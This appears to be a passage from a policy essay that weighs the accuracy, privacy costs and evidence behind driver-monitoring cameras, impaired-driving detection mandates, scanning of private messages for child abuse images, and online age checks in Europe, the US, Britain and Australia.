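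*Real-time feedback reduces the incidence of fatigue events in heavy vehicle fleets* (Lenné and Fitzharris, 2016), an earlier study of 49 trucks in South Africa, found a 93% fall in fatigue events with the same technology. It did not separate the alarm's effect from the employer's, so it supports the combined result but provides little evidence about sharing.

Ordinary cars lose little of this gain under the European data clause, because private motorists have no dispatcher. The choice is harder for truck and van fleets. Employers have a good case for a live alert about a driver who is falling asleep, since other people on the road are also at risk. Their case for keeping clips is much weaker, because none of these studies shows that the clips prevented anything.

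### A return of 2.82 for every dollar

Fitzharris and colleagues estimated the value of fitting driver monitoring to every car and van in the Australian state of Victoria. They started with the 4,729 crashes a year that put someone in hospital. An in-depth study of 393 crashes suggested that distraction or drowsiness contributed to 39.3% of the 4,729, or 1,858. They assumed the technology would prevent 70% of those 1,858 crashes or make them less severe, sparing about 1,418 people a serious injury each year. At a little over A$1 million per injury, the saving is A$1.51 billion. Fitting 5 million vehicles at A$106.65 each would cost A$534 million, so the benefit is 2.82 times the cost.

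That compares a single year of savings with a one-time cost to owners. Over 30 years, as new cars replace old ones, the ratio rises to 21.8. Monash University's *Driver monitoring technology could prevent thousands of serious road injuries* quotes Fitzharris calling the technology "overwhelmingly cost-effective". The calculation is conservative in some respects, since it leaves out deaths and crashes caused by alcohol and assumes people still suffer minor injuries in the crashes that the technology makes less severe.

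Both ratios depend on an assumed effectiveness of 70%. Fitzharris and colleagues chose that figure after looking at studies of warnings, which cut fatigue or distraction events by 50% to 66%, and studies of automatic braking and lane-keeping, which cut particular kinds of crash by 30% to 80%. They acknowledge that nobody has run a field trial of the combination. With the other numbers unchanged, the combination would still repay its cost in the first year if it were about 25% effective.

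A bigger problem is that the A$106.65 covers the camera and its connection to the car's other systems, but not the automatic brakes and lane-keeping that produce part of the benefit. Many older cars don't have these features, and in cars that do, the brakes would prevent some of these crashes without a camera. Watching the driver therefore adds less benefit than the calculation implies, though a camera at this price could still easily be worth it.

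Co-author Mike Lenné is chief safety officer at Seeing Machines and supplied the cost estimates. The paper discloses this and states that Fitzharris did the economic analysis independently. Lenné also co-wrote both truck studies. Much of the evidence for these cameras involves a company that sells them. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but it makes the separately funded 21-driver trial more valuable than its size suggests.

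All the benefits in the estimate come from the car acting on live data. Immediate deletion would not reduce any of them.

### False warnings

European carmakers have to design the distraction system to minimise false warnings. The official spot checks reveal little about whether they have succeeded with ordinary drivers, because the checks require only one test driver, who has no glasses, hat or beard unless the carmaker chooses to allow them. Euro NCAP requires carmakers to report false alerts per hour for drivers who differ in age, sex, complexion, eyelid opening, facial hair and eyewear, and five-star cars need more than 2,000 km of testing on public roads in the EU.

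These systems vary widely in quality. NRMA reports that Subaru's built-in system detected only about 10% of severe driving impairment in the Australian track tests and had a false alarm rate of 33%, presumably meaning that a third of its alarms were wrong. Guardian did much better. Drivers were 27 times more likely to have a near-crash in the five minutes after one of its alarms.

Reducing false alarms usually means missing more real events. The National Transport Commission's *Heavy Vehicle Driver Fatigue Project*, an Australian study of truck drivers, used a threshold for eye measurements chosen to produce few false positives, even though it would miss some drowsiness.

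A mistaken beep does little harm by itself, but a driver who hears too many will turn the system off and lose the correct warnings too. The beep can also distract the driver. In a survey reported in the British Safety Council's *Distraction from driver assistance tech emerges as leading road safety risk*, 24% of transport professionals named technology that takes drivers' eyes off the road as the most severe risk. The survey measured opinion, and that category covers far more than gaze warnings.

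The Commission must report by 7 July 2027 on whether the required safety systems work as intended. The regulation explicitly requires error rates only for the system that warns about speeding. The report would be much more useful if it also gave the number of false distraction warnings per hour and the share of drivers who switch those warnings off.

### A car that refuses to start

The United States has ordered a much stronger intervention, but hasn't yet put it into effect. A 2021 law directs NHTSA to require new passenger vehicles to detect impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. The detection has to be passive, meaning the driver doesn't have to do anything, such as blow into a tube. The car may monitor their driving for signs of impairment, measure whether their blood alcohol is over the legal limit, or do both.

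The rule was due in November 2024. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, explains the delay and gives no new date. No car in production can passively detect whether a driver's blood alcohol is at or above the limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre. Most driver-facing cameras look for drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. NHTSA also hasn't decided what a car should do if it detects impairment during a journey, since stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

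The case for the mandate is strong despite these problems. In 2023, 12,429 people died in American crashes involving a driver at or above the alcohol limit, about 30% of all road deaths. NHTSA estimates that alcohol helped cause 94% of crashes involving such a driver. Police can check only a tiny share of trips, while a sensor in the car could check all of them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted to keep the mandate.

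The difficulty is the number of sober drivers. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and the estimate for alcohol-impaired driving is 127 million episodes. Treating each episode as one trip gives a base rate of about 0.06%, or one trip in 1,800. The formula for correct flags from the first section then gives the following results, if the technology is equally accurate for sober and impaired drivers:

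| Accuracy | Sober trips wrongly flagged each year | Impaired trips missed each year | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.27 billion | 1.27 million | 5% |
| 99.9% | 227 million | 127,000 | 36% |
| 99.99% | 23 million | 12,700 | 85% |

At 99.9% accuracy, someone who drives three times a day would be wrongly flagged about once a year. NHTSA estimates "millions to tens of millions" of errors at this accuracy, well below the 227 million that simple multiplication gives, but doesn't show its calculation. The lower range would make sense if the 99.9% applied to drivers near the legal limit, who are the hardest to classify. Most sober drivers have drunk nothing, so a breath sensor should rarely mistake them for drunk drivers. A camera might do so more often, since tiredness and illness also change how people look and drive.

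If every car had technology that detected drunk drivers with 99.9% accuracy, and every drunk driver it stopped stayed off the road, it could prevent up to about 11,700 deaths a year. It would also wrongly flag roughly 19,000 trips for each death prevented. Most people would probably accept a false flag that delayed them by a minute. But if the car won't move for the rest of the night, some of the people wrongly flagged will be stranded somewhere dangerous or unable to reach a hospital.

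A second test would greatly reduce false alarms. If the car asked flagged drivers to blow into a breath sensor that was also 99.9% accurate, and the two tests' errors were unrelated, only about 227,000 sober trips a year would fail both. It is unclear whether this would satisfy a law that calls for passive detection. A narrower option is to fit breath-test ignition locks only to the cars of people with a drink-driving conviction. NHTSA considers these locks proven for that group, and the base rate of drink-driving is presumably much higher among them. But the locks don't affect drivers who haven't yet been caught. The European Union requires only that new cars make such a lock easy to install.

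The American law's definition of the technology covers detection and intervention but sets no limit on what the car may store or share. NHTSA lists privacy among the issues it still has to address. Drivers have reason to care, since General Motors has already sold data on how its customers drove. A car can use a sensor reading to determine whether it should start and then delete the reading, as European gaze systems are required to do. If cars instead kept a record each time they flagged a driver as drunk, almost two-thirds of those records would be of sober people, even at 99.9% accuracy, and an insurer or the police might believe them.

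## Scanning private messages for child abuse images

Some email and messaging companies search their users' messages for sexual images of children. The software checks every message, but the company doesn't need to keep those in which it finds nothing. This resembles the European gaze camera, which deletes its data at once. Scanning differs from the camera in that companies report what they detect to outsiders, usually to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house that passes the reports to police in the user's country. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo scan messages voluntarily in the European Union.

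A report can lead the police to a child who is still being abused. Removing copies of the images also helps people whose abuse ended years ago, since strangers may still be sharing the images. It is much less clear how often scanning achieves either, even though the EU has twice let the legal basis for scanning disappear and could observe the effects.

### Three techniques and their errors

Hash matching begins when analysts at bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, confirm that an image is illegal. Software then converts the image into a hash, a short string of numbers. PhotoDNA, a widely used system, shrinks the picture, removes the colour, divides it into a grid and measures how the brightness changes within each square. Resizing a picture barely alters its hash, so the software counts two hashes as a match if they are close enough.

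The European Commission's 2022 impact assessment for a permanent scanning law put PhotoDNA's false-positive rate at no more than one in 50 billion. At that rate, a service that checked a billion images a day would wrongly match about one image every seven weeks. But the estimate covers only matching errors. A correct match is still useless to the police if an analyst put the wrong image on the list of known abuse images, or if the image is legal in the user's country.

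Classifiers look for new abuse images. Engineers train a model on pictures that people have labelled as abusive or harmless, and the model then scores each unfamiliar picture. The company chooses the score at which it flags a picture. The impact assessment reported that a classifier from Thorn, an American charity, found 80% of the abuse images in a test collection, and that 99.9% of the images it flagged were abuse.

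A much smaller share of the classifier's flags would be correct in private messages, because abuse images are far rarer there than in the test. If half the test images showed abuse, Thorn's figures imply that the classifier wrongly flags about 0.08% of harmless pictures. If one in every 100,000 pictures people send shows abuse, only about 1% of the flags would be correct, and a reviewer would look at about a hundred innocent private pictures for each abusive one. The proportions of abuse images in the test and in private messages are both assumptions, and a company can reduce false flags by raising the threshold or combining the score with other signals.

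Grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes, usually shows up in text. Software looks for patterns across a conversation, such as a large age gap or a request to move to another app. Microsoft told the Commission that its tool was 88% accurate, meaning that human reviewers dismissed 12 of every 100 conversations it flagged. That figure doesn't measure how many groomers the tool missed.

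The EU's current rules treat the techniques differently. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) requires a person to confirm new images and suspected grooming before a company reports them, but not matches to known images. Text scanners may detect suspicious patterns but must not be able to work out what a conversation is about. How a scanner could spot grooming without inferring something about the content is hard to see. Companies must delete data at once when they find nothing. They may keep suspected abuse for at most 12 months, for purposes such as reporting it, blocking the account and handling an appeal. (OpenAI similarly keeps flagged images even for business customers with zero data retention.)

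The choice between these techniques depends on how much a correct flag helps, as well as on accuracy. A known image may be decades old, and the child in it may have grown up. A new image is more likely to come from abuse that is still going on, so a correct flag from a classifier may be worth much more than a correct hash match. The IWF notes in *EU Failure on Child Safety* that hash lists grow only because somebody first detects and confirms unknown material. AI also produces new images that no list contains, and the IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

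### A father's photographs

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment. He took some with his phone, which copied them automatically to Google's cloud storage. A doctor diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics. Two days after he took the photographs, Google disabled his account, and it later reported him.

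In 2022, The New York Times reported on a father whose photographs Google's classifier had flagged as child abuse images. Hash matching could not have flagged them because they were new. San Francisco police obtained a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and files, and concluded that no crime had occurred. Google still refused to restore his account, so he lost his email, contacts and photographs of his son's first years.

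Human review did not prevent this. Google told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures. They also hadn't seen the nurse's request, which showed that the photographs were innocent. The EU's requirement for human confirmation might therefore have made no difference, although its rules on complaints could have helped him afterwards. Those rules require companies to offer an appeal and tell blocked users that they can go to a regulator or a court.

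His case also shows how much data a single flag can expose. Google's software flagged a few photographs, and the police then received data from across his digital life. They had good reason to look, and they cleared him. A classifier's false positives are harmful partly because a responsible police force has to investigate them.

### Scanning before encryption

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can read it. The company that carries the message can't read it, so scanning on its servers finds nothing. One way around this is to scan the message on the sender's device before it is sent, which is called client-side scanning.

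Apple proposed a version of this in August 2021 for photographs that users were about to upload to iCloud. The phone would compare each photograph with a list of hashes and attach the encrypted result to the upload. Apple could open the results only after about 30 matches in one account. A reviewer would then check the matches before Apple reported the user to NCMEC. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year.

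Within weeks, researchers had extracted the hashing software from iPhones and made harmless images whose hashes matched those of other pictures, which showed that outsiders could create false matches. This did not prove that Apple would have reported innocent people, because the threshold and the human check were there to catch such errors. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

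Security researchers' main objection, which has little to do with error rates, is that software which can search a phone for one kind of content can search it for any other. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, 2021) argued that a government looking for a banned leaflet would only have to add its hashes to the scanner's list. The phone's owner could not tell, because nobody can recognise a picture from its hash. The paper also warned that criminals could attack the scanner and that people could alter illegal images slightly to avoid a match. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community, says the researchers see such scanning as bulk interception spread across every device.

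The IWF proposes a milder measure that it calls upload prevention. An app would check a picture against the list of known abuse images before encrypting it, and block it if it matched. The IWF compares this to malware detection and says that it leaves encryption untouched. It also says that governments could not turn the tools on their critics, because the law would not allow it.

The comparison with malware detection works if the phone blocks the picture without reporting it to anyone. With this closed-loop processing, a false match would leave the user with one undelivered photograph. But the police would have nothing to investigate, so they would lose most of what they value in scanning. The safeguard the IWF describes against political misuse is a legal one, so it protects people only in countries where the government obeys the law and doesn't rewrite it.

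Another on-device check, Apple's Communication Safety, already looks for nudity in pictures that children send or receive. It warns the child and reports nothing to Apple. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, wondered whether this feature would satisfy the EU's plans. A reader replied that it protects children from nudity, while the EU wants to catch adults who share abuse images. A warning may stop a child from sending a picture to a groomer, but it doesn't stop adults from trading images among themselves.

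The European Court of Human Rights ruled on a related demand in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). Russian law required messaging services to store the contents of all messages for six months and records of who communicated with whom for a year, and to help the security services decrypt messages. In 2017 the security service ordered Telegram to help it read the encrypted messages of six people suspected of terrorism. Telegram refused, saying this would weaken encryption for everyone. The court agreed. It found that the law violated the right to private life and that a duty that weakened every user's security was disproportionate even to the aim of fighting terrorism.

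This ruling doesn't settle whether scanning on the device is lawful. Apple's plan didn't require anyone to hand over a key, and the phone would have checked for particular images instead of exposing whole conversations. But the court objected to a measure that affected everyone to reach a few suspects, and that objection applies to any scanner installed on every phone.

### Two gaps in European law

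EU rules on electronic communications forbid providers from monitoring messages without users' consent. Until 21 December 2020, these rules covered phone calls and texts but not messaging apps or webmail. A change in telecoms law then brought those services under the rules, and companies that had been scanning for child abuse images for years no longer had clear permission. Reports from EU accounts fell by 58% in 18 weeks.

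The IWF and Freshfields' *An Uncertain Path Forward* (2026) both use this figure to show the effect of legal uncertainty. Facebook's decision to switch off its scanning of private messages in the EU explains much of the figure. Facebook was then by far the largest source of reports, and Google and Microsoft carried on scanning.

The EU created a temporary exemption in 2021 and extended it in 2024 until 3 April 2026. The Commission then proposed another two years. Parliament preferred an extension to August 2027 with a narrower scope, and talks with member states' governments failed. On 26 March 2026, Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported that the head of Europol,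 the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern the same day. Germany's federal police, the BKA, predicted a drastic fall in reports.

The second gap lasted 17 weeks, almost as long as the period in which reports had fallen by 58%. This time Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced that they would keep scanning. In June the BKA was still receiving more than 500 American reports a day, according to *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026). The daily average in 2024 was about 560, so reports had fallen by at most about 11%. The BKA told Meister that the numbers had always fluctuated and that it could not yet link the decline to the lapse.

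Its president, Holger Münch, had sounded more worried. osna.fm's *Niedersachsen Pushes for European Framework to Combat Online Child Abuse* quotes him describing a noticeable decrease in reports since the exemption ended. Both statements can be true, since a fall of several per cent is noticeable but may still be due to chance. Such a fall is much smaller than 58%, though. The IWF says the 2026 lapse exposed the consequences of political delay, but the figure it gives as evidence comes from 2020.

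Germany is only one country, and smaller companies may have stopped scanning without much effect on its totals. Still, the two gaps suggest that the number of reports depends mainly on whether the largest companies keep scanning. The law matters because it influences that decision. Facebook stopped scanning when the rules changed in 2020, though its parent company kept scanning in 2026.

The reports that continued during the gap support the critics less than they seem to. Meister concludes that the exemption is unnecessary because the companies relied on other grounds, such as their own terms of service or the EU's Digital Services Act. But The Guardian's *‘Irresponsible failure’* (2026) described scanning during the gap as illegal, while the IWF says that no rule explicitly prohibited it. The preamble to the new exemption states that general data protection law is not enough by itself. If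 the companies kept reporting only by breaking confidentiality rules, they showed that they were willing to take a legal risk, not that scanning needs no legal basis.

Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, brought the exemption back in the summer. Parliament added an exclusion for encrypted messages on 9 July, and governments accepted it. Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 took effect on 31 July 2026 and runs until 3 April 2028.

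Under Parliament's wording, the exemption does not cover messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" matter most because they extend this limit to scanners on the phone, which read messages before the app encrypts them.

### What a count of reports measures

Neither gap measures how many children scanning protects. A report records that a company found something and passed it on. The number of reports rises if another company starts scanning, one picture spreads widely, or a company splits its findings into more reports.

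Germany's federal police, the BKA, received 205,728 NCMEC reports in 2024, according to figures it published with the interior ministry and the child abuse commissioner (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). Of these, 106,353, or 52%, concerned something that was criminal under German law. The rest, about 270 a day, did not.

Meister's article calls the other 48% false reports, which is fair from the point of view of the people reported. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the German parliament, told Meister that the irrelevant reports intrude on the intimate lives of minors in particular. But the software may have been wrong in fewer than 48% of the reports, because some pictures may have been illegal in the United States but not in Germany. And 52% is a high share of correct flags for a system that looks for something so rare.

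The irrelevant reports also take up time that police could spend finding abused children instead of checking harmless pictures. BKA officers are already overwhelmed by the number of reports, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. More scanning could therefore produce more reports but fewer rescues if police staffing doesn't keep up.

Münch said that 75% of leads let the police identify a suspect. If that rate applies to the criminally relevant reports, the police could identify a suspect from about 80,000 reports in one year. He expects the rate to rise to 95% if internet providers have to store everyone's IP addresses for three months. Scanning messages has therefore become an argument for storing IP addresses in bulk, which the EU's courts have limited.

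Other figures are harder to interpret. Reports connected to Austria rose from 15,882 in 2023 to 21,830 in 2025, according to a government answer published by the Austrian Parliament, but the government keeps no statistics on the number of offences. The Commission says that reports of newly created abuse material have increased more than 200-fold in three years and reports of grooming twelvefold, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. Abuse itself can hardly have grown 200-fold in that time. AI-generated images explain part of the rise, and changes in what companies look for probably explain some of the rest. By comparison, the IWF's analysts confirmed abuse images in 312,030 reports in 2025, 7% more than in 2024.

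A better test would count identified victims and convictions that began with a scan, then estimate how many of those cases the police would have found anyway. Comparing the number of victims identified before and after Facebook switched off its scanner would have been a good start, but the Commission has had to evaluate the exemption without that comparison. In its 2023 report, the Commission said it had too little data to decide definitively whether the exemption was proportionate, but found no sign that it was disproportionate. A representative of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital rights group, says the Commission's assessment still gives no clear answer on mass scanning, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*.

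The two halves of the 2023 finding don't count equally, because European law puts the burden of justification on whoever wants to limit a right. A lack of evidence against scanning is therefore not enough to justify it. However, the data are missing largely because governments and companies didn't provide them, and reports may have led to the rescue of children whose cases ministries failed to record. Better figures may be available soon. Companies must publish their false-positive rates for each technique by the end of January 2027, and governments must provide their own statistics by the end of July.

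### Everyone's messages or suspects' messages

In May 2022, the Commission proposed a permanent law that would have let authorities order companies to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. Parliament rejected scanning of encrypted messages in 2023, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, eventually did too. According to Freshfields, the Council's position of late 2025 contains no compulsory scanning. It would permanently allow voluntary scanning and have the Commission consider within three years whether to add a duty to detect.

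The remaining dispute is over whose messages companies may search. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament's negotiators want companies to search only particular users' messages, with a judge's approval and only for known images. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that any text allowing mass surveillance would be unlawful and fail in court. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search everyone's unencrypted messages for known images, new images and grooming. France and Hungary have called grooming a red line.

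The IWF supports that full scope and argues that it isn't mass surveillance because nobody sees a message unless the software flags it. But the preamble to the temporary exemption, which the IWF welcomed, acknowledges that voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users. This also fits the European court's view that intrusion grows by stages. The IWF is right that an automatic check with immediate deletion is near the least intrusive end. Its evidence on public opinion is less convincing. In the survey it cites, 88% of respondents in Germany, Italy and Poland wanted their governments to back an EU law protecting children from online abuse, but most people would say yes to that whatever they thought about scanning.

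EDRi has campaigned against the law since 2022 under the slogan "Stop Scanning Me" and accepts only searches based on suspicion. The German Bar Association holds a similar position and also wants protection for messages between lawyers and clients. Its president, Stefan von Raumer, told Reuter that mass surveillance without suspicion doesn't become lawful just because companies do it voluntarily. Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

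Targeted searches can begin only once someone is a suspect. Police can find suspects through victims, tips, undercover work and arrests of other offenders, but a man who trades images only in private messages may never come to their attention. Under Parliament's limit to known images, a search of a suspect's messages would also miss new pictures of a child he is abusing now. Classifiers make more sense for searching suspects' messages than for any other use, because abuse images are far more common among suspects than among all users, so a smaller share of flags would be false positives.

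Of the three techniques, hash matching is the easiest to justify for everyone else's messages, because it rarely makes a mistake and doesn't require storing ordinary messages. Even the BDK, the German detectives' union, asked for it as the minimum standard in an April 2026 statement, when the exemption lapsed. The union also wanted a legally secure replacement for the exemption without delay. Scanning everyone's messages with classifiers or for grooming is harder to defend until companies publish error rates from real traffic. Low error rates could change that judgement, because the benefit of finding a child in current danger is so large.

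A sixth round of talks on 29 September 2026 ended without agreement on private messages. The Council's negotiators had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for these messages, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026). Ireland, which chairs the Council, then considered approaching the leaders of Parliament's political groups instead of its negotiators, though it denied having contacted the leaders.

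The institutions provisionally agreed in June to exclude encrypted messages, but a leaked Irish proposal would drop their explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association fears that this would permit scanning on the device, Reuter reports. The latest compromise proposal would combine voluntary scanning with broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft called that ridiculous, since Parliament had wanted targeted measures to replace mass scanning and would get both. Negotiators meet again on 8 December 2026. If they fail to agree, the temporary exemption continues until April 2028, when companies could face a third gap.

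## Checking users' ages

An age check requires some information about every user, unlike software that searches messages for abuse images, which can work without identifying the senders. A website can't pick out the children among its users without learning something about the adults too. In Britain, a 40-year-old who wants to watch pornography has to prove their age, because otherwise a 14-year-old could claim to be 40.

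How many adults this affects depends on where a site puts the check. *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, covers five social media services that check age only when someone tries to open adult material. Between 2% and 5% of their active British users completed a check each month from July to November 2025. A pornography site has to check everyone, and so does a social network with an enforced minimum age, unless it already has good evidence of a user's age.

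### What each method takes

To check an identity document, a site or its contractor asks for a photograph of a passport or driving licence, and often a selfie to compare with it. The site only needs to confirm that the user is old enough, but the document also shows a name, an exact date of birth and usually a number that a fraudster could use.

Face-based estimation needs only the selfie. Engineers train a model on photographs of people whose ages they know, and it estimates the age of a new face without a name. This method accounted for 68% of the checks completed on the pornography services Ofcom studied. Two social media services told Ofcom that they process the face only on the user's device and receive little more than a pass or fail and the time and method of the check. If the device also deletes the picture immediately, this is close to closed-loop processing.

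Some companies infer age from behaviour. A model analyses how someone uses their account and guesses whether they are a child, so users don't have to provide anything new. These companies argue that demanding documents would mean collecting far more data from young people. But the model has to keep analysing everyone's activity, and it can't be used to protect a child until it has analysed theirs for a while.

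A token reveals the least to the site. An organisation that already knows someone's age, such as a bank, issues a digitally signed statement that they are over 18, and the site checks the signature. In a well-designed system, the bank doesn't learn which site asked. But somebody still had to identify the person beforehand, and a child can borrow a parent's unlocked phone. The nearest existing equivalent is digital identity services, some of which let people reuse an earlier check. They accounted for only 2% of completed checks on the pornography services in Ofcom's sample, and one company dropped them after a week because users were giving up partway through.

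### How often a face scan is wrong

The US standards agency, NIST, tests age estimation software on large collections of official photographs. In 2014 the best program's estimates were off by an average of 4.3 years. In results from 2024, the leading program's error was about 2.75 years on visa-type application photos and border photos, averaged over both sexes and 13 ages, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*.

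Errors are smaller for teenagers. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports an error of 1.88 years at ages 13 to 16 for software from the British company Yoti, the best result in October 2024. But the software put only 57% of these teenagers in the 13-to-16 age band, and it wrongly put 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12 in that band. ROC (2026), an American vendor, has since announced that it leads the 13-to-16 ranking, so the best error is presumably a little lower now.

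An average error of 2.75 years will often put people near the age limit on the wrong side of it. If the estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true age, their standard deviation is 2.75 × √(π/2), or about 3.45 years. The table shows how many people in every 1,000 would then pass a face scan.

| True age | Pass if the software must estimate 18 or over | Pass if it must estimate 25 or over |
|---|---|---|
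| 15 | 192 | 2 |
| 17 | 386 | 10 |
| 20 | 719 | 73 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 927 |

With the limit set at 18, the software would misclassify 281 of every 1,000 20-year-olds as children and let in 386 of every 1,000 17-year-olds. Ofcom therefore recommends a higher "challenge age", like the shop policy of asking anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age. Setting it at 25 would stop nearly all the 17-year-olds, but 927 of the 1,000 20-year-olds would need a second check, often with an identity document. Face estimation spares most 30-year-olds from showing a passport but does little for people in their late teens and early twenties.

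Real errors are less regular than a bell curve. When NIST resumed its tests in 2024, it found that errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. A selfie taken in a dark bedroom may also be harder to judge than a visa photograph. Different companies lead on different measures. In August 2025, Yoti had the lowest error at ages 13 to 16, while Idemia was least likely to pass a minor in two of the tests with a challenge age of 25, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*. A month later, Biometric Update's *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance* reported that Regula had the lowest error across world regions. A site with mostly young users could easily choose the wrong product if it relied on an overall ranking.

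Allowing repeated attempts makes it more likely that a minor will pass a face check. FBC News reported that Australia's online safety commissioner described one platform that had allowed users an average of 24 face checks a day. If a 17-year-old has a 1% chance of passing each time and the errors are independent, 24 attempts raise that chance to about 21%. The errors wouldn't be fully independent, since the face is the same, but a teenager can change the lighting or the angle. Limiting attempts would reduce this risk without reducing anyone's privacy.

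### Guessing age from conversations

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the model uses how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how their use changes over time and what age they have given. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics users discuss. OpenAI already processes conversations to answer them and to look for signs of self-harm, so age prediction needs little new data, but it puts the data to a new use.

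If the model classifies an account as a child's, the account moves to a teen version, which has no adverts and limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play and some other material. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in the teen version by mistake.

An adult who has been placed in the teen version can leave it by verifying their age with Persona, an outside company, which asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. The document must show a full name, a date of birth and a photograph, though users may cover its number. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Adults who refuse can keep using the teen version. Those who verify their age get the adult version, and OpenAI stops running age predictions on their accounts.

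OpenAI's help page says that its age prediction is imperfect but gives no error rate. If it mistook 1% of 100 million adults for minors, a million people would have to choose between a restricted service and a face scan. Some adults might also be misjudged more often than others. For example, a teacher who discusses homework all day seems more likely than an accountant to be mistaken for a teenager.

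Other chatbot companies also estimate users' ages. Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, announced in October 2025 that it would stop open-ended chats for under-18s and combine its own age-estimation model with checks by outside companies such as Persona. Anthropic, which requires users of its Claude app to be adults, said in December 2025 that it was developing software to spot subtler signs in conversation that a user is a child.

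The best outside evidence on this kind of inference comes from social media. Ofcom compared the number of users that four services treated as children with its own estimates of how many children used them. Some services' numbers were consistently lower, which suggests that they were missing many children, although Ofcom's estimates included people who weren't logged in. Ofcom told services to replace or supplement inference unless they could prove that it worked. *Ofcom investigates TikTok over 'serious doubts' its age checks work* (Young, 2026) reports that the regulator also opened an investigation into TikTok's checks in July 2026. This evidence gives some force to the safety argument for collecting more data, because inference, which requires the least from users, also seems to miss the most children.

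### Britain after a year of checks

Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography, or material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to use effective age checks to keep children away from it. Ofcom counted more than 69 million completed checks on 32 services by the end of that year, compared with 3 million in the previous six months. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain were checking ages, ten had blocked British visitors, and 26 had done neither.

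Ofcom also tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14 between October 2025 and March 2026. In a month, 8% of the children visited a pornography site. Half of those who did reached only sites with age checks, and 87% of all the children's visits lasted under 30 seconds, so many children probably saw an age check and left.

Five children visited pornography sites both in this study and in an earlier one, done before the checks began. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy who had previously used only Pornhub tried 25 different sites. Five children are far too few to measure an effect, but American studies of web traffic also found users moving to sites without checks, which may carry worse material.

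On social media, the share of 11- to 17-year-olds who recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks was 70% before the duties began and 73% afterwards. The share who had seen something that upset or scared them fell from 29% to 24%. Neither figure separates the effect of age checks from the effects of moderation and recommendation systems. The share of 15- to 17-year-olds who visited at least one of the three biggest dating apps was 12% in May 2025 and 12% in December, though the samples were small.

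Only 5% of 11- to 17-year-olds admitted using a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to reach content or features meant for older people. Others surely did so without admitting it. Daily VPN users in Britain rose from 1.2 million to 2.2 million after the checks began, but nobody knows how many of the extra million were children rather than adults protecting their privacy.

The checks have probably made pornography harder for children to reach, at least on the large sites, but nobody has yet shown that harm has fallen. The government nevertheless plans to bar under-16s from some social media in spring 2027. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) prepares for that rule. According to *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban*, it accepts four methods for checking that users are at least 16, down from seven for checking that they are at least 18, and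 all four use photo identity documents either directly or as a fallback. About 150,000 British 16- and 17-year-olds have neither a passport nor a driving licence. *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that many adults would have to verify their age too.

### Australia's under-16 rule

Australia was the first country to require large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The rule took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of that month, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, an announcement by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator.

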